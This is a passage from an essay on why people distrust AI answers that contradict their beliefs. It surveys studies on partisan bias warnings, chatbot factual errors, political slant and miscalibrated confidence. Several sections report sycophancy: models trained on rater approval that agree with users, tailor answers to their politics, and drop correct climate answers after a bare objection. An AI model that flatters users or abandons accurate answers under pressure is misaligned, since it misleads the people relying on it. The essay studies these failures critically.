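A rival explanation is that people who doubt an AI may simply have started with different beliefs, like the two users in the Bayesian example, without wanting any particular answer to be true. An observer might mistake their doubt for bias.

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that people who reason soundly can move in opposite directions on the same evidence if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. This kind of analysis could help explain an odd result that Daniel Batson published in 1975. He gave young people at a church programme an article that claimed to expose the resurrection as a hoax. Those who believed that Jesus was divine and accepted the article as genuine believed more strongly afterwards. If they thought that the world would constantly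 test true faith, they might reasonably have seen a severe test as a sign that their faith was true.

The philosopher Neil Levy (2026) takes this defence further in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, arguing that most people, including those who reject settled science, believe what they have most reason to believe. Nobody can check more than a tiny part of what they know, so everyone relies on other people's word. It makes sense to prefer sources who seem competent and share our values, because they are less likely to exploit us. A Republican who trusts Republican leaders on climate change is doing the same thing as a Democrat who trusts climate scientists, since neither could assess the data alone. Levy adds that distrust of official health advice is highest in the groups with the worst health, who have often suffered neglect or unethical experiments.

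One weakness of this defence is that people partly choose whom to trust. If the tax-cut supporter trusts a commentator because the commentator praises tax cuts, his wish has already affected his reasoning before the AI contradicts them both. Levy could answer that shared values are evidence of the commentator's goodwill, but a commentator can mean well and still be wrong about revenue.

Levy also warns that many people don't believe what they say in surveys. He and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six existing conspiracy theories and one they had invented, in which the Canadian military was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons. People who endorsed the invented theory also endorsed 4.08 of the other six on average, compared with 0.50 among those who rejected it. Over half of those who endorsed it agreed both that 5G masts spread the coronavirus and that the virus didn't exist.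 They were probably joking or not paying attention. Similarly, some people who tell a researcher that ChatGPT is biased may only be showing support for their party.

### Telling the two accounts apart

In the usual experiment, Democrats and Republicans see the same evidence, and each side rates it more highly when it suits them. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand objected in 2020 that this design can't separate motive from prior belief. Democrats and Republicans want different things to be true, but they also already believe different things and trust different sources, and either difference would produce the same result.

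Paying people for correct answers narrows the gap between what the two parties' supporters report about the economy. This could mean that people had been insincere before or, as Levy points out, that they started giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. He agrees with the political scientist Alexander Coppock that researchers currently have no decisive way to distinguish the two explanations.

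*The Fake News Effect*, a 2024 paper by the economist Michael Thaler, reports a related experiment. Participants guessed the answer to a factual question on a political subject such as crime or immigration, choosing a figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, and estimated how likely it was that the message came from a source that always told the truth rather than one that always lied. Because they thought both directions equally likely, their prior beliefs gave them no reason to trust one message more than the other. They still thought a message more likely to be true when it favoured their party.

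This is strong evidence that wanting something to be true can directly affect trust in a source. But it depends on people having reported their guesses accurately. Someone who gave a round number but suspected that the true figure was higher would look biased when he wasn't. The method could also work with AI if researchers asked the supporter for his middle estimate of what a tax cut does to revenue, had an AI tell him that the truth is higher or lower, and asked how far he trusts it. None of the AI experiments described below did this, so their results have to be read with both accounts in mind.

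### Why attempts to correct people rarely backfire

Correcting a false belief rarely seems to strengthen it, though people who worry about motivated reasoning sometimes fear that it will. This possibility, called the *backfire effect*, became well known after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that some conservatives became surer that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then found almost no sign of the effect in experiments with more than 10,000 people and 52 political issues. Nyhan has since written that backfire effects are rare and do not explain why false political beliefs last.

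A reasonable person would need to distrust an AI strongly before its answer should make him surer of the belief it contradicts. If an AI always criticises tax cuts, whatever the truth, its answer gives a supporter no evidence about revenue and should leave his belief unchanged. To make him surer that tax cuts pay for themselves, the AI would have to be more likely to deny it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose he thinks that an honest AI would deny it 1% of the time if it were true and 99% if it were false, while a hostile one, which tends to hide good news about tax cuts, would deny it 95% of the time if it were true and 50% if it were false. Even then, he would need to be more than about 69% sure that the AI was hostile, and few people distrust a system they chose to consult that much.

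Doubting the system therefore usually limits how far an answer moves people, without pushing them the other way.

### What happens when people hear that the AI leans against them

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much that limit matters. They asked Americans about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing and that tax cuts pay for themselves. Of 2,414 people, 93% held at least one. The 2,144 people in the final sample each discussed one of the beliefs they held with GPT-4.1, a ChatGPT model, over three rounds. The researchers had told the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

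Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- a control group, which saw only a waiting screen;
- a group that read a general warning that AI systems may be biased, without naming a direction;
- a group that read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's views;
- a group that read the same warning plus facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photograph of him beside a politician from the other party.

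Democrats saw photographs of Altman with Donald Trump and read about his million-dollar gift to Trump's inauguration. Republicans saw photographs of him with Nancy Pelosi and read about his donations to Democrats. All the photographs and information were real.

In the control group, agreement with the rejected belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people who read the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 among those who read the longer one, which also discussed Altman. The longer warning cut the AI's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the shorter one cut it by 23%. In the control group, 34.4% of people abandoned their belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the longer warning. The general warning had no detectable effect.

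Afterwards, people who read the longer warning also rated the conversation as less persuasive, were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, and trusted chatbots slightly less in general. Their transcripts were longer and more argumentative, but no more dismissive, according to another AI that compared them in pairs. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best, since people who had merely stopped listening would have written less.

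It seems at least as plausible that the warning gave people a fair reason to question the source, just as a juror would reasonably ask more questions after learning that a witness is a friend of the accused. If party identity had driven the extra arguing, the warning should have affected strong partisans most, but DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans. Nor did the effect depend significantly on a measure of partisan hostility that included a question on whether a person's party identity was connected to their core moral beliefs. The effect also persisted whether or not the person's own party favoured the belief. Subgroup comparisons can easily miss real differences, but these results give little support to the identity-protection explanation.

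Whether or not the discount was reasonable, it made people less accurate by the economists' standard, because the AI was arguing for the economists' view. The researchers told Republicans that the system leaned left and told Democrats that the same system leaned right, and both groups discounted it by similar amounts. Politicians now make such accusations too. Trump has often called AI "woke", and Republicans in the control group were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them. A party leader can therefore make an AI's answers less persuasive on every subject without rebutting any of them.

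### Why a warning can fail

Another large study found that warning people about an AI's bias did not reduce its influence on them. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 people write about political questions with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured the left's side on the death penalty and genetically modified crops and the right's side on fracking and votes for convicted criminals, according to *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a UNN news report on the version that *Science Advances* published in 2026. A survey afterwards found that participants' own attitudes had moved towards the AI's side. The researchers told some participants before or after writing that the AI was biased, but their attitudes moved just as much.

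The two studies are compatible, because people can doubt a claim only if they are presented with one. ChatGPT told DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants that they were wrong, and they could reject that. A writing assistant suggests how to end a sentence, and the person can use the suggestion or type something else without having to judge a claim. Most participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study didn't notice that the suggestions were slanted. Mor Naaman of Cornell, a member of the team, said of an earlier study that writing with an AI "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" (AIhub, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023). People felt that they were expressing their own thoughts.

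Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* summarises the researchers' explanation that users in effect write the biased opinion themselves, which can change what they think. Vaidis's study across 39 laboratories found the same effect when people wrote essays without AI. Someone who has just written three sentences in favour of fracking can therefore distrust the software and still be influenced by what they wrote.

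The warnings may also have differed in content. UNN quotes Naaman as saying his team had warned people that the AI would be, or had been, biased. If those warnings didn't name a direction, they resembled DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning, which also failed. A person told only that an AI may be slanted can't tell which way to correct for it. The studies also measured different things, since whether tax cuts pay for themselves is a factual question and whether the state should execute murderers mostly isn't.

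The tax-cut supporter is likely to be most suspicious when an AI openly contradicts him, which is also when he can most easily check what it said. The same system might influence him more while it helps him write to his senator, when he has no factual answer to doubt.

### Disagreement about personal choices

Atakan Atamer, Olivia Pinto and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied what people do when an AI disagrees with them about their own lives. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports that 482 American adults each read one of three dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, then made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it. An AI then either supported their reasoning or challenged it.

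Support from the AI made people more confident in their choice. A challenge from the AI did not significantly reduce their confidence, but it lowered their opinion of the AI. They saw it as more machine-like and worse at understanding emotions, and were less interested in using AI for such conversations again.

These dilemmas had no right answer, so ignoring the challenge was not necessarily a mistake. A person may know better than any chatbot what she can forgive. It is harder to defend treating the AI as a good judge when it agrees but dismissing it as a mere machine when it disagrees. If its agreement is a reason for more confidence, its disagreement has to be a reason for less, because her confidence beforehand should equal the average confidence she expects to have afterwards. Suppose she is 70% confident and expects the AI to agree with her 80% of the time. If its agreement would raise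 her confidence to 73%, its disagreement should lower it to 58%.

This is some of the better evidence for motivated doubt about AI, but confidence in a choice isn't quite the same as a probability, and a fall that is not statistically significant could still be real. The study also doesn't show how people react when an AI contradicts them on a matter of fact, where they could look up the answer.

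### Disagreement from one's own side

Levy suggests that people listen most to those who share their values, and he cites evidence that politicians are especially persuasive when they speak against their own party's line. An AI that presented itself as a fellow Democrat or Republican might therefore persuade people to accept unwelcome facts. In an experiment reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American partisans to state their position on a political issue they cared about. Each then discussed the issue with a chatbot that claimed to belong to either their party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them.

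The conversations did not appear to change anyone's position. Afterwards, people rated their trust in AI. The table compares the other three groups with people who had talked to an agreeing bot from their own party, on trust and on satisfaction with the conversation (a scale from 1 to 5).

| Chatbot | Difference in trust in AI | Difference in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −0.50 | −0.80 |
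| Other party, agreed | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagreed | −0.26 | −0.71 |

Participants were less satisfied when a bot disagreed with them, whichever party it supposedly belonged to. Disagreement alone doesn't explain their loss of trust, because a bot from the other party that agreed with them lost nearly as much trust as a bot from their own party that disagreed. The bot that lost the least trust was from the other party and disagreed with them. Trust seems to have fallen most when a bot didn't behave like a member of its supposed party. Participants may have concluded that such a bot was malfunctioning or pretending, which would be a sensible conclusion if, for example, a Republican chatbot argued like a Democrat.

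This may also explain why the bot from a person's own party didn't have the advantage that a dissenting politician has. A Republican senator who accepts climate science risks losing votes, so her listeners can infer that she finds the evidence strong. A chatbot takes no such risk, and its party membership comes from instructions that someone typed. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the trust analysis in advance. It also compares groups, so it doesn't show how far any one person's trust fell.

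### Doubt with nothing at stake

People also reject AI verdicts that have nothing to do with their values. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether strangers were telling the truth about events such as a car accident or an operation. An AI lie detector that the researchers had invented for the experiment gave a verdict on each statement and its confidence in that verdict. Some participants learned that it was right 89% of the time, and others 54%.

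When the AI rated a statement as true, people's ratings stayed close to its own, on average within about 5 points on a 100-point scale. When it rated a statement as a lie, their ratings were about 19 points closer to believing the speaker than the AI's. The more confident the AI was that a statement was a lie, the further people's ratings were from its own. This made people with the good detector much less accurate than the detector alone. Given a random true statement and a random false one, the detector would rate the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, but the people using it would do so only 76% of the time.

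Part of this could be caution about extreme ratings, since people who hedge end up further from a very confident verdict than from a hesitant one. But that doesn't explain why people trusted confident verdicts of honesty so much more than confident accusations. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and find it socially costly to call someone a liar. They also found that people who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed more from its verdicts. A woman told by an AI that the evidence points to her brother's guilt would have all these reasons to doubt it, as well as her love for him.

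A more general distrust of machines could also explain some doubt. Psychologists call it *algorithm aversion* when people prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even though the algorithm does better. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, although they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* notes that people who have seen an AI err may turn to a human adviser instead, even if the AI typically performs better. Sometimes people distrust a machine simply because they know it is one. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment in which bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate in a game, until the players learned that they were bots.

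Algorithm aversion is unlikely to be the main reason people doubt an AI that contradicts a core value. It applies to welcome and unwelcome answers alike, and it is far from universal. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. *For Me or Against Me?* reports four studies in which people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and accepted it more readily, if an AI had made it instead of a human. A decision such as refusing an application isn't a factual claim, but the result shows that people don't always resent bad news more when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person.

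### Asking another system

A user who doubts one AI can ask another, and the experiments suggest that many would like to. People in Kim and colleagues' study were most satisfied with a bot from their own party that agreed with them. In He, Horne and Nevo's second study, most liberals and most conservatives chose the fact-checking bot that shared their politics. Atamer and Pinto's participants lost interest in using AI for similar conversations after it challenged them.

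Changing systems is sometimes good practice. If the tax-cut supporter asks three AIs and considers all three answers fairly, he learns more than he would from one. But he can mislead himself if he stops at the first one that agrees with him. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of correctly telling him that tax cuts lose revenue, independently of the others. He then has a 49% chance of getting the answer he wants within three tries and a 67% chance within five. He will probably remember that last answer but not how many systems he asked to get it.

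A user who objects to an AI's answer may get the same AI to withdraw it. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 AI models tested abandoned a significant share of their correct answers about climate when users objected. A user who already wants to doubt an answer may take its withdrawal as proof that it was wrong.

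An agreeable system does particular harm when someone needs an outside opinion. Cheng (2025) points out that people often ask for personal advice because they want an unbiased view, and that unearned approval can reinforce harmful beliefs and give people a false sense that they were right. Cheng says factual questions don't carry the same risks. This distinction is less clear when a core value is involved, because a user who asks whether the Exodus happened may also be asking whether he has lived his life well.

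### Changing what the answer means

People can also accept that the system works but reinterpret its result. The sociologists Aaron Panofsky and Joan Donovan studied an extreme case in 2019. Users of Stormfront, a white nationalist website, had posted the results of their genetic ancestry tests, and some had learned that they were not as white as the movement required. This threatened both their core value and their membership of the group.

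Some users doubted the source of the results. They told people who were disappointed to ignore the test and trust their family history or what they saw in the mirror, or they claimed that the testing companies were controlled by Jews and had falsified the results. But many users accepted the genetic data and argued about what it showed. They said that a small African or Asian percentage was statistical noise, or that an ancestor so far back didn't count. A few began to debate whether the movement should redraw the boundaries of whiteness. On the whole, users tried to help the disappointed person stay in the group.

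Some of the users' technical points were sound. Testing companies estimate ancestry by comparing a customer's DNA with samples from people living today, and many geneticists would agree that small percentages are unreliable. The users' mistake was to apply these criticisms selectively. Those who got the result they wanted mostly celebrated it and didn't ask about the reference samples.

Ordinary users can make milder versions of this move. If the supporter is told that tax cuts lose revenue, he might reply that by "pay for themselves" he only ever meant that growth recovers part of the cost, or that the cuts break even over thirty years. The first claim is much weaker than the original, and evidence supports it in many cases. He may have meant it all along. He could check by looking at what he used to say and asking himself whether he would have corrected a friend who claimed that the government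 would end up with more money. If he would have agreed with the friend, he has changed his claim because of the AI's answer, and the AI deserves some credit for that.

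## How often are such doubts about AI systems justified?

A person can have a poor motive for doubting an AI and still be right. The tax-cut supporter may have looked for a fault in the AI only because he disliked its answer, but AI systems do get facts wrong, some lean to one side, and many change their answers to suit the user. Researchers have measured all three problems, though seldom on the same questions. The rates vary so much with the question that he can't rely on any single figure to decide whether to trust an answer about taxes.

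### Factual errors

In May 2026 Forum AI, a start-up led by Meta's former head of news partnerships, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%. Forum AI also reported that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, a much stricter standard because an accurate answer can fail it by citing a poor source.

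Even the 36% is hard to apply to a particular answer, because a long reply counts as wrong if one detail is wrong, although the user may have needed only the rest. Forum AI also used its own AI model to grade the answers, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded by asking to review the underlying data. In a narrower test of seven chatbots, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to a summary of an NPR report linked in Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of those findings.

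Many errors come from facts that have changed. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026 (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established false claims, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister in mid-September, about two months after Andy Burnham had replaced him. Asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini once correctly subtracted July's arrivals from the total up to 1 August, but this left the arrivals on 1 August in its answer.

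Chatbots do worse on claims that are spreading before anyone has checked them. From February 2026, Full Fact reporters asked several chatbots about false claims just before publishing their own articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Several chatbots described AI-generated pictures as real photographs. Full Fact didn't report how many questions the reporters asked, so the error rate is unknown. The questions were also harder than most of what people ask, because they were about claims that professional fact-checkers had thought worth investigating.

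The results of older tests also depended on how the testers chose their questions. In August 2025 the American company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on ten false news claims. It worded each claim neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone might who was trying to get around the safeguards. Mediafax's *Cele mai populare 10 chatbot-uri cu inteligență artificială furnizează utilizatorilor informații false* reports that about a third of the answers contained false information, from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. With 30 prompts per chatbot, Claude's 10% would be three answers. Two-thirds of the prompts were leading or hostile, so the test measured resistance to manipulation more than accuracy on ordinary questions.

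NewsGuard found more false answers than a year earlier, partly because chatbots had stopped declining questions when they lacked information. But Sims's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that when the BBC and other public broadcasters tested chatbots on news stories in 2025, 37% of answers had serious errors, down from 51% in an earlier BBC test. About 45% had some kind of problem, most often with sources. The results can differ because a chatbot that answers more questions can make more mistakes on one test even if its accuracy improves on another.

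People may get much worse health answers from an AI system than it is capable of giving. In a 2025 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford wrote medical scenarios and gave them directly to GPT-4o and two other models of that period, which named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When members of the public discussed the same scenarios with the same models, the participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people without an AI. Users often left out important details. The models are now old, but a good system can still give a wrong answer when a person describes a problem badly.

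### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

Yudkowsky's imaginary AI had been right 99% of the time when it claimed 99% certainty. Full Fact graded the chatbots it tested on whether their answers were accurate, consistent and up to date, and Forum AI graded accuracy, bias and sources. Neither result shows how often a chatbot is right when it claims to be 99% sure, so neither gives the tax-cut supporter the kind of record Yudkowsky's builder had.

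The evidence suggests that an answer's tone and polish are poor guides to its accuracy. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said that answers had the same confident tone whether they were right or out of date. Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. Length may partly explain Forum AI's finding, because an answer with 20 claims has more chances to include a false one than an answer with three.

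Training can make a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions matched its accuracy closely before the final stages of training and noticeably less well afterwards. The usual way of scoring models also rewards guessing, because it counts only correct answers. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of obscure facts. One answered almost everything and was right 24% of the time and wrong 75%. The other declined about half the questions and was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%. The first model would rank higher under the usual scoring, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

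When an AI reports what experts think, it also needs to represent their confidence accurately. The UNESCO and University College London report on climate answers, published in November 2026, tested whether models knew how confident climate scientists were in various findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The leading models answered about 78% of these questions correctly and the smallest freely available ones 47%, according to the Russian account *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026). "Most economists disagree" is also a claim about expert opinion. An AI can be right that experts lean one way but wrong about how many do or how sure they are, for example by telling the tenants' organiser that economists universally reject rent control.

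### Slant in opinions and in facts

Some evidence supports the tax-cut supporter's suspicion that the AI leans left. In Forum AI's test, the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left, while Grok's mostly favoured the right. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a recent study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of a political questionnaire. But the result can depend on the method. Timoneda also cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

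In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the political slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-wing lean, though Democrats saw a smaller one. Their agreement matters because perceived slant is weak evidence of real slant when it is reported only by people who disliked the answers.

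The companies' own measurements are more reassuring. OpenAI graded replies to about 500 political prompts, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, for bias. It also estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Few ChatGPT conversations are about politics, however, so that figure doesn't show how often the political ones are biased. In a test published in November 2025, Anthropic asked models to argue pairs of opposing positions and compared how well they argued each side. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed on 94% of the pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%. Both companies were grading their own products, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

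None of these results shows whether the AI misreported what tax cuts do to revenue. Most concern opinions, or how evenly a system treats two sides. A system could favour higher taxes and still report budget figures accurately. An answer that suits one party isn't by itself evidence of slant. For example, an accurate report of the Clark Center's votes on tax cuts will please Democrats more than Republicans. The supporter would have better evidence of slant if the AI reported economists' views faithfully on taxes but softened them on rent control.

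### Accurate text that leans

A system's answer can also favour one side without stating anything false. The San Francisco study, for example, found that rent control helped sitting tenants stay but led landlords to cut the supply of rental housing. A summary that opens with the tenants and mentions the landlords in a subordinate clause gives a different impression from one that does the reverse, though both are true. Calling the rules "protections" or "restrictions" has a similar effect.

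*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 1,912 Americans. Each person read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher, from a liberal point of view, or from a conservative one. According to PsyPost, the AI summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis. PsyPost also reports that the researchers chose obscure events because they doubted that text about famous ones would change anyone's attitudes.

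Afterwards, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries, 3.67 after the liberal version and 3.36 after the conservative one. The 0.1 difference between Wikipedia and the default summaries is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one point in the liberal direction. It was statistically significant for the whole sample, but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately.

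The effect is therefore small, and it shows only that GPT-4o's summaries influenced readers in a more liberal direction than Wikipedia's did, which may also be slanted. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Further checks suggested that it framed many similar events in a liberal way, even without being told to write as a historian. A member of the team, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, called the effects modest but said they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts, though the experiment didn't test this.

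This kind of slant rarely causes a conflict between a fact and a core value, because it gives the reader no claim to reject. The supporter who distrusts the AI's direct statement about revenue is probably doubting the part of its output where slant would be easiest to detect.

### How training on approval teaches agreement

Sycophancy is largely a by-product of how companies make their systems helpful. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it on examples of questions with good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. A second model learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model until the second model gives its answers high scores.

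The raters can't check every fact, and they tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If two replies about tax cuts are equally well written, a rater who believes that tax cuts pay for themselves may sincerely think that the one confirming it is better. Repeated over thousands of prompts, this preference trains the model to agree. Timoneda connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Beyond a certain point, training the model to please raters lowers the quality that the ratings were meant to measure.

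Approval from ordinary users can have the same effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained of constant flattery. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings.

Sycophancy gives people good reason to distrust an AI that agrees with them, but it is a weaker explanation for an unwelcome answer. Suppose an AI that knows a user's opinion contradicts him 60% of the time when he is wrong and 3% of the time when he is right. Its disagreement is then 20 times as likely if he is wrong as if he is right, while its agreement is only about 2.4 times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong (97% against 40%). These figures are invented, but any system that leans towards agreeing with its user gives more information when it disagrees. Sycophancy is therefore a reason to check welcome answers more carefully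 than unwelcome ones.

### The same question from different users

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems in the summer of 2026 to find out how far they adapt to a user's politics. In most conversations, a fictional user revealed a view over several messages, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The users were identical except for their views. On climate change, an answer scored 10 if it fully matched the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by people. On abortion, an answer scored 0 if it said abortion should be illegal in all cases and 10 if it said abortion should be legal in all cases.

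| AI system | Climate: average answer to strong sceptics | Climate: average answer to strong believers | Abortion: share of questions declined | Abortion: lowest and highest average by type of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 7% | 4.82, 8.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.82 | 9.94 | 92% | few answers |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.97 | 10.00 | 76% | 0.09, 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 78% | 6.65, 8.35 |
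| Gemma 4 | 9.47 | 10.00 | 100% | no answers |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.78 | 8.35 | 85% | 0.07, 4.05 |

Four systems gave climate sceptics and believers almost the same answer. Timoneda counts Google's Gemma as a fifth such system, which is generous because Gemma took a position in only a little over half of its answers to sceptics, compared with nearly all of its answers to everyone else. When it did take a position with sceptics, it usually gave the scientific consensus.

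Grok was the exception. Its answers averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user, but between 22% and 31% of its answers to sceptics took their side outright. In an earlier test by the campaign group Global Witness, reported in The Nerve's *A solid line-up of truth-tellers* (December 2025), Grok gave climate-denial material to a user who appeared to distrust science. Radio Free (2025) notes that this user hadn't revealed any beliefs about climate.

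The systems differed much more on abortion, a question no evidence could settle. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and moved towards the user's view. Claude declined 97% of the time, except with strongly conservative users, whom it answered 35% of the time. When DeepSeek answered, it gave strong conservatives and liberals nearly opposite positions. These answers were moral opinions, not factual claims, but they show that most of the systems will adapt to a user on some political subjects. All six adapted when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint elsewhere reflects developers' choices, not an inability to adapt.

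GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, although both were also among the systems tested. The main results held when only one model's scores were used, and a human coder's scores for a sample of 700 answers agreed fairly well with theirs. A bigger problem is that such results go out of date. Grok 3, tested with the same script in February 2026, adapted its abortion answers to both liberals and conservatives, but by July Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives.

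An AI system's accuracy may also depend on the user's background. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* describes an MIT study in which researchers put a short biography before each factual question. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate when the biography suggested little education, and accuracy tended to fall most when the person was also not a native English speaker. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer a question about nuclear bombs for a less educated Russian but answered it correctly for a highly educated user. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

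In 2026, the accuracy of AI answers still depends on the language of the question. In the UNESCO and University College London tests, models averaged 88.6% correct in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so they were wrong nearly twice as often in Swahili.

### When the user argues back

The same researchers also tested what happens when a user disputes a correct answer. Illingworth reported that all 15 models in this experiment abandoned a significant share of their correct answers. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) says the researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and then presented invented evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*. Some models came to endorse the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

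News accounts differ on how often AI models abandoned correct climate facts when users mildly disagreed. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that they did so eight times out of ten. Global Issues, which carries the United Nations' own news report, says that *of the answers that changed*, eight in ten did so at the first objection. The second version fits the other results much better. If accuracy fell by about 33 points and eight in ten changes came at the first objection, that objection overturned roughly 26 answers in every 100, not 80.

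That is still a lot, and most of these changes of answer came after a remark such as "I don't think that's right", which contains no evidence. By contrast, a system that changes its answer when given new evidence may be behaving sensibly, even if the evidence later turns out to be invented, because the system often cannot check it.

These findings seem to conflict with Timoneda's, in which most systems held firm on climate change, but the two experiments applied different kinds of pressure. Timoneda's users described their doubts before asking the question, and their follow-ups asked only for a direct answer, without saying that the first one was wrong. In the other experiment, users disputed the answer itself. Some had first introduced themselves as climatologists, policy advisers or climate sceptics, but according to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* this alone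 did not change the models' accuracy. In both experiments, then, a sceptical identity made little difference for most systems. Timoneda also cites another study that found two to three times as much sycophancy under sustained argument as under a direct question.

The type of question may also have contributed. Timoneda scored answers to one broad question about climate change, a topic on which models have seen a great deal of consistent text, while the other team used a range of common misconceptions. The sets of models also differed, and models vary in how well they resist falsehoods. In conversational tests by a researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, described in Stuff (2026), Claude resisted them best, with Grok and ChatGPT fairly close behind and Gemini and DeepSeek further back. Those tests were about the content of films and novels, so the ranking may not apply to climate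 or taxes.

### What the kind of question suggests

Users can't look up the error rate for their own question, but they can identify what kind of question it is. The UNESCO and University College London results give the clearest breakdown because the project tested several tasks on one subject. The third column adds a comparable question about taxes or rent.

| Task in the climate tests | Correct answers | Comparable question |
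|---|---|---|
| Recall a textbook fact | 88–96% (best models) | What did San Francisco's 1994 rent law cover? |
| Say how confident scientists are | about 78% (leading models) | How many economists think tax cuts pay for themselves? |
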